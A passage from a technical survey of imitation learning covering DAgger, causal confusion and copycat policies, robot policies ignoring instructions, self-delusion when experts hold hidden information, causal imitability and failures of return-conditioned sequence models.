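DAgger needs a label for every state the learner visits, or about 20,000 labels for twenty laps of the kart game. Takeovers require fewer actions from the expert, but someone has to watch the robot. The box-assembly experiment had 720 attempts with takeovers over two rounds, which would be 120 hours of supervision if each attempt took ten minutes. People also had to judge the outcome of every attempt and reset the scene.

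Training this way is much easier with language models, because the expert is another model. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, the teacher accounted for about half the computation of on-policy distillation. A software agent can also make its mistakes in a disposable copy of the code.

Running DAgger with a half-trained driving policy on a real road can be dangerous, because DAgger improves by visiting the states where the learner fails. Letting the expert act part of the time reduces the risk in early rounds, and so does having a supervisor who can take over. But a supervisor who steps in early keeps the worst states out of the dataset. Lauffer and colleagues found slightly better results when the expert took over later (32.6% of issues resolved after switches at turns 16–30, against 31.0% at turns 0–6), but the difference was only eight issues.

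The guarantee is also weakest where mistakes are most serious. If one wrong action can do as much harm as failing the whole task, u is 100 in the running example and the main term is 10, the same as for behavior cloning. An expert's label for a car that has already gone over a cliff can't help the learner recover, so the policy has to learn to avoid the edge from states where the car is still on the road.

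## Policies that mistake effects of past actions for causes

A cloned policy can also fail because it relies on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, in which two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. Model A's input images show the windshield and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Model B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both reach a low training loss, but only model B drives well. Model A has learned to brake when the brake light is on, so it doesn't brake for a pedestrian if the light is off.

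Causal confusion is a policy's reliance on inputs that correlate with the right action in training but don't cause it. Its characteristic symptom is that the policy performs worse when it receives more information.

### Where the correlation comes from

In de Haan and colleagues' causal graph, the situation at each moment consists of several variables, such as a pedestrian's position and the state of the brake light. Some of them cause the expert's action, and the others are nuisance variables. The previous situation and the previous action can affect all of them. The light and the current action are connected like this:

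light now ← braking a moment ago ← pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → braking now.

The pedestrian's earlier position is therefore a common cause of the light and the current action, so the two correlate even though the light doesn't affect the driver. Switching the light on and off by hand wouldn't change the driver's braking. Unlike in the siren example, the recording contains everything relevant. The pedestrian is in the image, and a policy that based its actions on the pedestrian would be correct.

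Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver brakes once, for 50 frames in a row. A light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the previous frame. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in only two frames, one when braking starts and one just after it ends, so it is 99.8% accurate. A policy that brakes for pedestrians but is wrong in one frame in a hundred is 99% accurate. Held-out recordings of the same driver contain the same pattern, so the first rule also scores higher in validation. But if that rule controls the car and the light is off at the start, the light stays off and the car never brakes. The second policy nearly always brakes as soon as a pedestrian appears.

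Causal discovery from the recordings doesn't solve the problem either. The PC algorithm would test whether a variable gives any more information about the expert's action once the previous situation and action are known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a task in which a car has to get out of a valley. The two true causes shared 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable shared 0.654. Given the previous situation and action, these values fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the test would reject all three as causes. This happens because the current state follows deterministically from the past, which violates the faithfulness assumption.

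### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested cloning on MountainCar, on a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper and on the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In the confounded version of each task, the input included the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a small digit on the screen. In the original version, the extra number was random noise and the screen had no digit. Both versions used the same networks and demonstrations.

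With the original input, scores approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the confounded input, the policies either needed many more demonstrations to reach similar scores or never reached them. Yet all the policies had almost no error on held-out expert data, and in Pong the confounded policy had the lower validation loss.

The researchers had planted the nuisance variable in these tests. For a more natural case, they reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game GTA V with and without the car's past positions as input:

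| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out data (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

Giving the policy history as input made it better at predicting the expert but cut the distance it drove by 46%. Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain this, because it would have worsened held-out perplexity. But the table can't show what the policy relied on. It may have copied past actions, or it may have failed because its own mistakes led to sequences of positions that weren't in any expert recording.

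### Searching for the right causes

The remedy in de Haan and colleagues' paper starts by training one network that can act on any subset of the input variables. With n variables, a mask G is a list of n ones and zeros that marks each variable as a cause or not. The policy for a mask is

π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where X ⊙ G replaces the masked variables with zeros. The network f also receives the mask, so it can distinguish a hidden variable from one that happens to be zero. Training uses random masks, which puts 2ⁿ policies into a single network.

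The second stage searches for the best mask, in one of two ways:

- **Expert queries.** Policies with random masks act in the environment. The expert then labels the states where the policies disagree most, and the search favors masks whose policies match these labels.
- **Reward.** A policy with one mask acts for a whole episode. The search records the total reward, tries another mask and gradually favors the masks that earn more.

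In the driving example, when a frame shows a pedestrian and the light is off, a policy that depends only on the pedestrian brakes, while one that depends only on the light does not. A single expert label for that frame rules out the second policy.

Thirty variables give more than a billion masks, too many to test one by one. The search therefore assumes that each variable adds a fixed amount to a mask's score, regardless of which others the mask includes, so it has to estimate only one weight per variable. This could fail when two variables are useful only together, such as the speed of the car ahead and the distance to it.

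On MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward identified the true causes and scored nearly as well as policies with the original input after tens of episodes. Searching by expert queries also identified these causes, with far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds of labels to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. The demonstrations contained enough information to train the right policy, so the search only had to choose among existing policies, while DAgger had to train new ones.

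The Atari games were harder because a screen doesn't come as a list of variables. De Haan and colleagues first trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image and reconstructs it, to describe a screen with 30 or 50 numbers. This compression alone lowered scores. The search by reward removed the effect of the added digit in Pong and UpNDown and reduced it in Enduro, but expert queries didn't work in any of the three games.

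The method also needs each input to describe a separate feature of the scene. When the researchers used a random rotation to mix MountainCar's three inputs, the score fell from −137 to −145 for the search by reward and from −140 to −165 for expert queries.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) had less success with the method. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, they tested it on six simulated robots. They couldn't run it on two of them, which had too many input variables. On the other four, its average reward was lower than ordinary cloning's from the same inputs.

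### Masking without expert labels or rewards

Both versions of the search let unreliable policies act, which can be dangerous outside a simulator. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use something experimenters can often control anyway, the starting state. They set it at random for each expert demonstration, and no partly trained policy has to act. (The method does need some runs with random actions to train an autoencoder for the images, and these can be dangerous too.)

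At later steps, almost everything in the scene shares a cause in the past. Randomizing the starting state removes this connection at the first step. For each observed variable, the method checks whether any part of the starting state is statistically dependent on both that variable and one of the expert's next few actions. If not, it masks the variable. For example, a pedestrian's random starting position affects both the camera image and the driver's braking, so the pedestrian stays in the input. The brake light at the start does not depend on the pedestrian's position, so the method masks it.

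Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, this test doesn't mask a true cause. They assume, among other things, that causal relations stay the same over time and that the expert responds only to information about the underlying state. The test may still keep a nuisance variable. For example, a second display of the pedestrian's position would pass the test even if the driver never looked at it.

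In two simulated tasks, the researchers added a marker of the expert's last action to the image. Masking did much better than plain cloning in both. In the task of balancing a pole on a cart, it did almost as well as covering the marker by hand. It fell further short of that result with a two-jointed arm, probably because the autoencoder had not fully separated the marker from the rest of the image.

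*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) introduces OREO, a method that discourages the policy from depending on any single object, without trying to identify causes. OREO uses an autoencoder that assigns one of 512 codes to each patch of an image. Patches that show similar things, such as the paddles in Pong, tend to get the same or similar codes. During policy training, each code has a 50% chance of being dropped, along with every patch that has it.

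The main test used 27 Atari games with the previous action on the screen. Scores are on a scale where random play is 0% and human play is 100%:

| Method | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 73.2% | 44.1% |
| De Haan and colleagues' network, without the search | 71.7% | 36.2% |
| Dropping random single units | 79.0% | 47.4% |
| Dropping random blocks | 91.7% | 49.8% |
| OREO | 105.6% | 51.2% |

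OREO scored highest in 15 of the games. Its advantage is much smaller in the median than in the mean, so a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving simulator, it raised the success rate from 43% to 70% on routes with one turn, and from 18% to 30% on routes with moving obstacles.

OREO also helped in Atari games without the added digit, possibly because ordinary screens contain nuisance variables too. In Pong, a policy trained on the full screen did poorly even when the score was visible, while one trained with the score covered did well whether or not the score was visible. But dropping parts of the input also helps prevent overfitting in general, so some of the gains may not come from reducing causal confusion.

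### Copying the last action

A policy can often infer the last action even when it isn't in the input. For example, two successive camera frames show how a car moved, and therefore roughly what the driver did. The policy may then learn to repeat the last action, which Wen and colleagues call the copycat problem. They expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and the history reveals them. A car waiting at a red light is a typical case. A policy that repeats the last action makes only one mistake on the recording, when the light turns green, but if it controlled the car, it would never drive off.

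One study looked for cloned policies that copy their past actions in six simulated robots. The policies saw joint positions from the last two time steps but no speeds. For each robot, a separate network tried to predict the next action from the previous nine actions. It was more accurate on the cloned policy's runs than on the expert's for all six robots, with about one-eighth the error on Hopper.

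Their remedy trains the policy against an adversary. The first part of the policy turns the input into internal features. The adversary is trained to predict the previous action from these features and the expert's next action, while the policy is trained to predict the next action and make the adversary fail. Because the adversary is given the next action, the policy can keep information that the two actions share and only has to discard what is specific to the previous one. The method also limits how much information the features can hold.

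These are average rewards on four of the robots:

| Robot | Cloning, one moment | Cloning, two moments | With adversary | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

The adversary helped on all four robots without any new data. The first column shows why hiding the history would have been a poor remedy, since a single moment doesn't show how fast the joints are moving. The second column shows that a policy can benefit from history and still copy past actions, as *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) also notes.

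Removing too much information can also hurt performance. A policy trained against an adversary that wasn't given the next action, and so penalized all information about the previous one, scored only 322 on Hopper, though it did as well as the full method on Walker2d. Randomly dropping past observations during training did worse than ordinary cloning on five of the six robots. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a version used by driving researchers that removes the car's past positions from half the training examples.

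Validation error again predicted reward poorly. On Hopper, adding the adversary without the extra limit on information made the policy's error on held-out expert actions more than ten times larger, yet raised its reward from 293 to 683. Wen and colleagues also report that their method did not yet significantly improve performance with images, the usual input for robots.

### Robots that ignore their instructions

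Newer robot policies receive camera images and a written instruction, and can learn to ignore the instruction. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo et al., 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot recordings from many sources. When told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three went to pick up a Coke can. The two tasks come from different parts of the collection, and surroundings vary little within each part, so a policy can predict the task from the scene alone.

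This correlation isn't an effect of past actions. It arises because each laboratory chose both its camera angles and its tasks. Xing and colleagues measure it with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if the viewpoint says nothing about the task and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large parts with no viewpoints or tasks in common, it is

4/(C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the viewpoints and tasks within the two parts. With one viewpoint and one task in each part, C is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals which part a recording came from, so it still rules out half the tasks. Only overlap between the parts can remove that information.

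An experiment on a real robot arm shows how useful overlap can be. Researchers fine-tuned π0, a policy pretrained extensively on robot data, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When they swapped the viewpoints, the policy succeeded only 20% of the time and often did the wrong task. Adding recordings of a third object from both viewpoints raised success on the swapped combinations to 75% and eliminated the wrong-task behavior. Adding computer-generated images of each original task from the other viewpoint instead raised success to 55%.

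The third object's recordings are close to interventional data about the viewpoint, because someone varied the viewpoint while keeping the task the same. More varied viewpoints don't help if the viewpoint depends on the task. In a simulation, giving each task its own viewpoint increased the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 but reduced success on new combinations to zero.

### When hiding an input helps

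Hiding an input is safe if the remaining inputs still determine the right action. Robots are a good test because they usually receive camera images along with their own state, such as the gripper's position, which is an effect of their past actions.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high, then changed the table's height. These are the successes in 30 attempts:

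| Table height | With robot state | Without state, ordinary wrist camera | Without state, two wide-angle wrist cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cm | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 72 cm | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 cm | 0 | 17 | 29 |

In training, the gripper's absolute height was as useful to the policy as its height above the table. The researchers confirmed that the policy relied on absolute height by shifting the reported value to match the new table, which restored all 30 successes at both heights. Across their real-world tasks, removing the state raised average success from 0% to 85% at new heights and from 6% to 64% after sideways shifts.

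This worked only when the cameras showed everything relevant and the policy output movements relative to the gripper's current position. With just an overhead camera, success at new heights was 22%. When the policy instead output changes in joint angles, success at new heights was zero, because the right change depends on the arm's current pose, which the policy no longer received as input.

Weakening an input can work better than removing it. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?* that policies given both images and robot state did 15.8% worse than policies given only images. To find out when this happened, they ran an image-only policy on an assembly task and replaced its actions for ten steps with those of the policy that also saw the state. The swap did little harm during steady movements but clearly hurt performance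 when the robot had to locate a part and change its motion.

Lu and colleagues explain that the state is simpler than an image and lets the network reduce the training loss faster, so the network learns too little from the images. To correct this, they shrink the training updates to the part of the network that processes the state at moments when the motion is likely to change. The resulting policies outperform the image-only ones, so the state did contain useful information.

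Some tasks can't be done without history. A robot looking for a key has to remember which drawers it has already opened. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, tested four such tasks on a real robot. One of their baselines also had to predict its past actions, which is meant to make a policy use its history better. Their own method has a vision-language model pick out a few important moments, such as a drawer opening, and gives the policy only those images and the current one:

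| Task | Selected moments | Current image | Full history | Full history, predicting past actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers | 33.3% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Moving two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 60.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 40.0% |
| Solving a stacking puzzle | 56.0% | 6.5% | 21.0% | 52.0% |

Without history, the robot repeatedly opened and closed the same drawer. With the full history, it sometimes made the motions of dropping marshmallows with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration.

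Sobol Mark and colleagues argue that the main problem is coverage. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so a robot's own mistakes soon produce a history unlike any in the demonstrations. In a simulated task where the robot enters a password, they trained the network to report how many buttons it had pressed, which is what it needs to remember. Its reports became more accurate on unseen expert runs, but on its own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and its success rate fell from 56% to 19%. Selecting a few moments from the history helps because runs that differ in their details can then look the same to the policy.

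Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Workspace Models* (2026) still treats causal confusion and copying as risks of long histories. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found long histories less harmful than earlier work suggested. They trained almost 200 policies, and many did well with long histories when given a suitable network and enough data. On their version of the marshmallow task, a policy with 92 steps of history had a high success rate after training on only 100 demonstrations.

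The network architecture may explain part of the difference. Agarwal and colleagues found that a common type of diffusion transformer often failed with long histories. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer for all their comparisons, though the two designs may differ in important details. The robots and setups also differed.

Agarwal and colleagues also examined how long-history policies fail. In one task, the robot had to push a block to the center of a table and then back to the block's starting place. When the policies failed, it was usually because they didn't push the block properly. When they did return the block to one of the possible starting places, they usually chose the right one. The researchers suspect that the policies overfit to limited data, which makes their runs drift further from the demonstrations. They note that nobody has yet rigorously tested how far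 causal confusion explains failures in this kind of policy.

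## Imitating an expert who knows more than the learner

In the brake-light example, the recording contained everything the driver responded to. If the expert also used information missing from the recording, a policy may repeat its past actions for another reason. The expert's actions are then evidence about the missing information, and a model that learns to predict the expert learns to use that evidence. When the model acts by itself, it treats its own actions as evidence too. This self-delusion can affect even a model that predicts the expert perfectly.

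### The two-box problem

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows θ opens that box. A model trains on many records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include θ.

In these records, the box the expert opens always contains the prize. Someone watching the expert choose box a can therefore infer that θ = a, so P(prize | a) = 1.

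Now suppose the model has to choose. It has no information about θ, so it picks each box half the time. Its choice can't depend on where the prize is, so the belief about θ should stay at 1/2:

P(prize | do(a)) = Σ_θ P(prize | θ, a) · P(θ) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

A model that conditions on its own choice instead predicts the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked.

The two answers differ because of a single term. After an action a and an observation o, the belief about θ is

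P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) if the expert acted, and
P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) if the model acted.

The intervention removes P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if θ were the right box. It keeps the term for the observation, so a model can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Removing the term is correct only if θ is fixed before the action. Suppose a host waits for the choice and then puts the prize in the chosen box. Choosing box 1 then determines where the prize is, so P(prize | do(a)) is 1. The records from this game look exactly like those from the original one, so deciding whether to remove the term requires knowledge of the causal structure as well as the records.

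### A noisy expert

Suppose the expert picks the right box only 90% of the time, and the prize appears with probability 0.6 in the right box and 0.4 in the wrong one. The model opens box 1 and finds no prize:

| | If box 1 is right | If box 2 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the expert opens box 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of no prize in box 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Conditioning multiplies all three rows, which gives 0.18 and 0.03, so the belief in box 1 is 0.18/0.21 = 0.86. Treating the choice as an intervention leaves out the middle row. The products are then 0.20 and 0.30, and the belief in box 1 is 0.40.

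The empty box should make the model doubt its choice, but conditioning on that choice makes it more confident. Each time the model opens box 1 and finds nothing, conditioning multiplies the odds in favor of box 1 by 9 for the choice and by 2/3 for the outcome, or by 6 overall. After three failures in a row, conditioning gives a belief of 0.995 in box 1, while the correct belief is 0.23.

Ortega and colleagues simulated a similar case with a five-armed bandit, which is five slot machines ("arms") with unknown payoffs. The best arm paid off 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert chose the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In one run with conditioning, the imitator pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20, although it won only 5 times. The imitator settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs with conditioning, but ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all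 three runs with interventions. Three runs are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs, but the results fit the expected pattern.

### The link to Thompson sampling

The corrected imitator samples its next action from the distribution over the expert's actions, treating its own past actions as interventions and its past observations as evidence. It can do the equivalent more easily by drawing a value of θ from its current belief and then doing what the expert would do if that value were true. This is Thompson sampling, a standard reinforcement learning method for trying out options while learning which is best.

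In the noisy example, after one failure with box 1, the imitator draws box 1 from its belief with probability 0.40. It opens box 1 again with probability 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42, because it also copies the expert's 10% error rate. With conditioning, the probability would be 0.79. Thompson sampling explores while the belief is uncertain and stops as evidence accumulates. Under broad conditions, the imitator's policy converges to the expert's.

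### Factual and counterfactual teaching

A network that has learned to predict records has learned P(o | a), and it can't calculate P(o | do(a)) from that alone. Ortega and colleagues propose training it on different data:

1. Draw a value of θ, and show it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. Have the learner predict the expert's action, then sample the learner's own action from this prediction.
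3. Ask the expert what they would have done. The loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to the expert's answer.
4. Let the environment respond to the learner's action. The loss is −log of the probability that the learner gave to this response.

Step 3 is counterfactual teaching, because the expert describes an action that nobody took. Step 4 is factual teaching. The actions in the history are the learner's own, and they depend on θ only through earlier observations, so treating them as further evidence about θ doesn't improve the network's predictions. In the two-box game, the network would find the prize half the time and learn to predict 1/2.

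The procedure looks like DAgger but has a different purpose. DAgger deals with unfamiliar states, so its benefit shrinks if the learner can already match the expert exactly. When the expert knows a fact that is hidden from the learner, the bias remains however large the network or the dataset is.

Counterfactual teaching needs an expert on hand because a recording doesn't contain the answer to the question in step 3. Suppose the expert opened box 2 in a recording, and the learner opens box 1 during training. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because the expert opened it there because it contained the prize, so the learner would again find a prize every time. Even recordings of every possible sequence would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues treat learning only from recordings as an open problem that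 requires assumptions about what the hidden facts could be.

Factual teaching only needs the environment, so it can correct a model's forecasts without an expert. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings of ten switches were the same in every game, while those of the other five were random and known only to the experts. The experts always opened the lock, so a small transformer trained on their games learned to expect that the lock would open after its own moves too. The researchers measured this error as the KL divergence between the predicted and the true chance of success. Retraining on the model's own games, with failures marked as failures, reduced the error from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of locks the model opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

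Applying the two signals to language models is more complicated because any word in a conversation could come from the model or the user. The model's words are actions and the user's are observations, so the network has to learn how to treat each word in both roles. A two-word vocabulary gives 8 possible histories of length three, but 64 if each word can have either role.

### When the context reveals the hidden fact

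Self-delusion disappears if the learner can see θ. If a label shows which box has the prize, the learner's choice adds no information about where the prize is, so conditioning on the choice and intervening on it give the same forecast.

A strong hint nearly eliminates the error. Suppose a hint names the right box 99% of the time, and the model follows it. Its belief that the chosen box is right should be 0.99. If it treats its choice as that of an expert who is right 90% of the time, the belief rises to 0.999, an error of less than one percentage point. Without a hint, the same mistake would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.9. Ortega and colleagues expect the problem to be negligible in the many domains where observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and serious when observations are ambiguous and the agent can't gather more.

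### Learning the hidden fact during the task

Often a learner doesn't know the hidden fact at first but could work it out from what happens. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks of this kind, in which the hidden fact stays the same for a whole run. It compares off-policy imitation, which trains only on the expert's runs, with on-policy imitation, which also uses the learner's own runs.

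The first test was a five-armed bandit with 2,000 steps per run. The learner never saw its reward, but after each pull it received a signal, sometimes wrong, that said whether the arm was correct. The on-policy learner matched the expert wherever the signal carried any information. The off-policy learner matched the expert only in some settings, and a small change in the expert's error rate or in the noise could make it fail. When it failed, it picked a random first arm and kept pulling it, so it was right in only one run in five. Both learners calculated their beliefs exactly from the formulas above, so neither poor training nor a lack of data can explain the failure.

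The two-box game helps explain the sudden switch. Suppose a model already strongly believes in the wrong box. It treats its own choices as the expert's, so they reinforce this belief, while the outcomes weaken it. On average, the choices shift the log-odds more than the outcomes do if the expert is right more often than the outcomes point to the right box. In the noisy example these rates are 90% and 60%, so the wrong belief sustains itself. This also fits a surprising result in Swamy and colleagues' test, where the off-policy learner tolerated more noise in the signal when the expert made more mistakes. An unreliable expert's actions are weaker evidence, so misreading them does less damage.

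Swamy and colleagues also prove bounds on how much less reward per step the learner averages than the expert over a very long run. For an on-policy method such as DAgger, the bound is the learner's eventual error multiplied by the reward lost in recovering from a mistake. A learner that is wrong early on but works out the hidden fact can therefore still match the expert's average reward. For off-policy imitation, the bound is the sum of the errors from all steps, and for some tasks the loss is about that large. These results require that the learner can eventually identify the hidden fact and recover from its early mistakes, so interactive training can't help much if the learner gets to open only one box.

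They then trained neural networks on two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert knew the target. On HalfCheetah, the learner saw only whether its speed was above or below the target, and on Ant it found out the target at step 200. Giving behavior cloning the last five steps of history made it perform worse on both robots. DAgger did not decline sharply with history and, given enough time, predicted the expert's actions better with history than without it. Each setting had only four training runs.

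*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) tested whether more data would help by generating new expert data for every training update. The cloned policy still did much worse than the expert, and it closely matched the policy that treats its own actions as evidence about the hidden variable. The paper's method, which infers that variable, converged to the policy that treats its actions as interventions.

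### When imitation is possible at all

A hidden fact that changes at every step may never show up in the learner's observations. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) ask when a learner can still be sure of matching the expert's reward. They assume the learner has the causal graph and the expert's records but not the rewards.

In the paper's main example, drones film cars on a highway from above. The drivers respond to the tail light of the car ahead, which the drones can't see. In a simple version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver always makes the right choice and earns a reward of 1. Both choices are equally likely given the filmed positions and speeds, so a policy cloned from this data picks at random and earns 0.5 on average. No other policy with these inputs does better, because the right choice depends on a coin flip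 that only the tail light reveals.

Behavior cloning is safe if the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden variable affects both that action and anything else in the graph. For other cases, Zhang and colleagues give a test:

1. Delete every arrow that leads out of the expert's action. Any connection that still links the action to the reward is not an effect of the action.
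2. Look for a set of variables, all visible to the learner, that blocks every such connection.
3. If a set exists, clone the expert using only those variables as inputs. If none exists, no policy computed from the records matches the expert in every world with this graph.

The tail light fails the test because it affects both the driver's action and the reward, and the learner can't see it. If it affected only the action, the learner could ignore it. A clone would then accelerate and brake as often as the driver did in each visible situation, and its reward would have the same distribution as the driver's.

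The test can also require leaving out a visible variable. In a second highway simulation, the tail light affects the driver and a car in the left lane but not the reward. Hidden weather affects the left car's braking and the reward. The left car's braking helps predict the driver's action, since both respond to the tail light. But a clone that uses it will also respond to the weather, which the driver didn't do. Zhang and colleagues found that the distance between the clone's and the driver's reward distributions was 0.002 when the clone ignored the left car and 0.294 when it used every visible variable.

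Even if the test fails, the probabilities in the records may still make imitation possible. In one example, a hidden variable affects both the action X and the outcome Y, and X affects Y only through a recorded variable W. The expert chooses X = 0 82% of the time and also succeeds 82% of the time. A clone that chooses X = 0 at the same rate succeeds only about 70% of the time, because it can't match its choices to the hidden variable. But a learner that always chooses X = 0 succeeds as often as the expert. To work this out from records, the learner needs data on the outcome or on a variable, such as W, that carries all of the action's effect on the outcome.

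*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the conditions for imitability to independences that hold only in some situations, and notes that efficient algorithms can carry out the original test. The test requires someone to supply the causal graph, which is harder in practice than running the test.

### Choosing moves as if later moves will be bad

Developers sometimes train a model on a mixture of good and bad play, then condition it on success to get good play. Douglas and colleagues identify a problem with this approach, which they call predictor-policy incoherence. It arises even when no facts about the environment are hidden.

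In one example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the next two cards are. Any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds, but the model trains on players who choose at random.

After a diamond, a random player wins only by choosing two more diamonds, which has a probability of 1/4. After a heart, the probability is 1/2. Among winning games, the share that started with a diamond is therefore

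(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

A model that conditions on winning starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always play the remaining diamonds correctly if it started with a diamond. Its first move suits a player who will choose at random afterward. The model already predicts the training data correctly, so a larger model or more games of the same kind wouldn't help.

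The remedy is to let the model play, keep the games it wins and retrain on them. In this example, each round doubles the odds of starting with a diamond:

| Rounds of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting with a diamond | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Chance of winning | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

Douglas and colleagues prove that this process converges to an optimal policy if the original players sometimes take each possible action in each state. The proof covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, a fixed length and a reward of either 0 or 1.

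They also trained a small transformer on every possible game of tic-tac-toe and conditioned it on winning. Against a random opponent, its average score when moving first was 0.71, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised it to 0.83, but their measure of incoherence for the first player didn't fall (4.48 before, 4.63 after). The theorem guarantees a decrease only in the limit. The experiment therefore shows that play improved, but doesn't confirm that lower incoherence was the reason.

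### Why conditioning on a desired return fails

The Decision Transformer is a sequence model that takes a desired total reward, or "return", as input and predicts the actions that went with that return in its training data. This works well when actions have predictable results, but *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows why it fails when luck affects the results.

In their example, one action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third action is also a gamble but never earns exactly 1. The training data contain each action equally often. Among the runs that earned 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the first gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its expected reward is

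2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17.

More data won't change this. In the runs that earned 1, the gamble always paid off, so conditioning on that return hides the losses. A return of 1 in the record is evidence of good luck, but asking for a return of 1 doesn't improve the odds. Ortega and colleagues treat this as another case of self-delusion, because choosing a goal is an action and provides no evidence about hidden facts.

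Paster and colleagues prove that a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal only if conditioning on the goal doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. Conditioning on a return usually does change them. Their method, ESPER, sorts the runs into groups so that a run's group doesn't help predict how the environment responded. It then labels each run with its group's average return instead of its own. In the gambling example, a group could be all runs with the same action, so every run that gambled would be labeled −2.5, even if it won.

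They compared ESPER with ordinary return conditioning and with CQL, which estimates the value of each action. The best possible score on each task is 1:

| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a partly random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The problem is hard to see on standard benchmarks because most are deterministic or nearly so. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general effect as a preference for actions whose returns have a high upper tail rather than a high average.

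*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) defends a narrower use of the idea. If the definition of success matches the real objective, conditioning on success is a cautious improvement on the policy that produced the data. Its failures come from a mismatch between the two. In the gambling example, "earned 1" is a poor definition of success because it ignores the size of the losses. Retraining on successful runs would still help, since the safe action succeeds twice as often. Over two rounds, the safe action's share would rise from 2/3 to 4/5 and then 8/9, and the expected reward would rise from −0.17 to 0.30 and then 0.61.

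### Tests on language models

Douglas and colleagues describe how self-delusion could arise in a language model. Suppose the model must name a paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. In text written by people, a stated author is usually correct because the writer had seen the paper. The model may therefore treat its guess as good evidence and build on it in later sentences.

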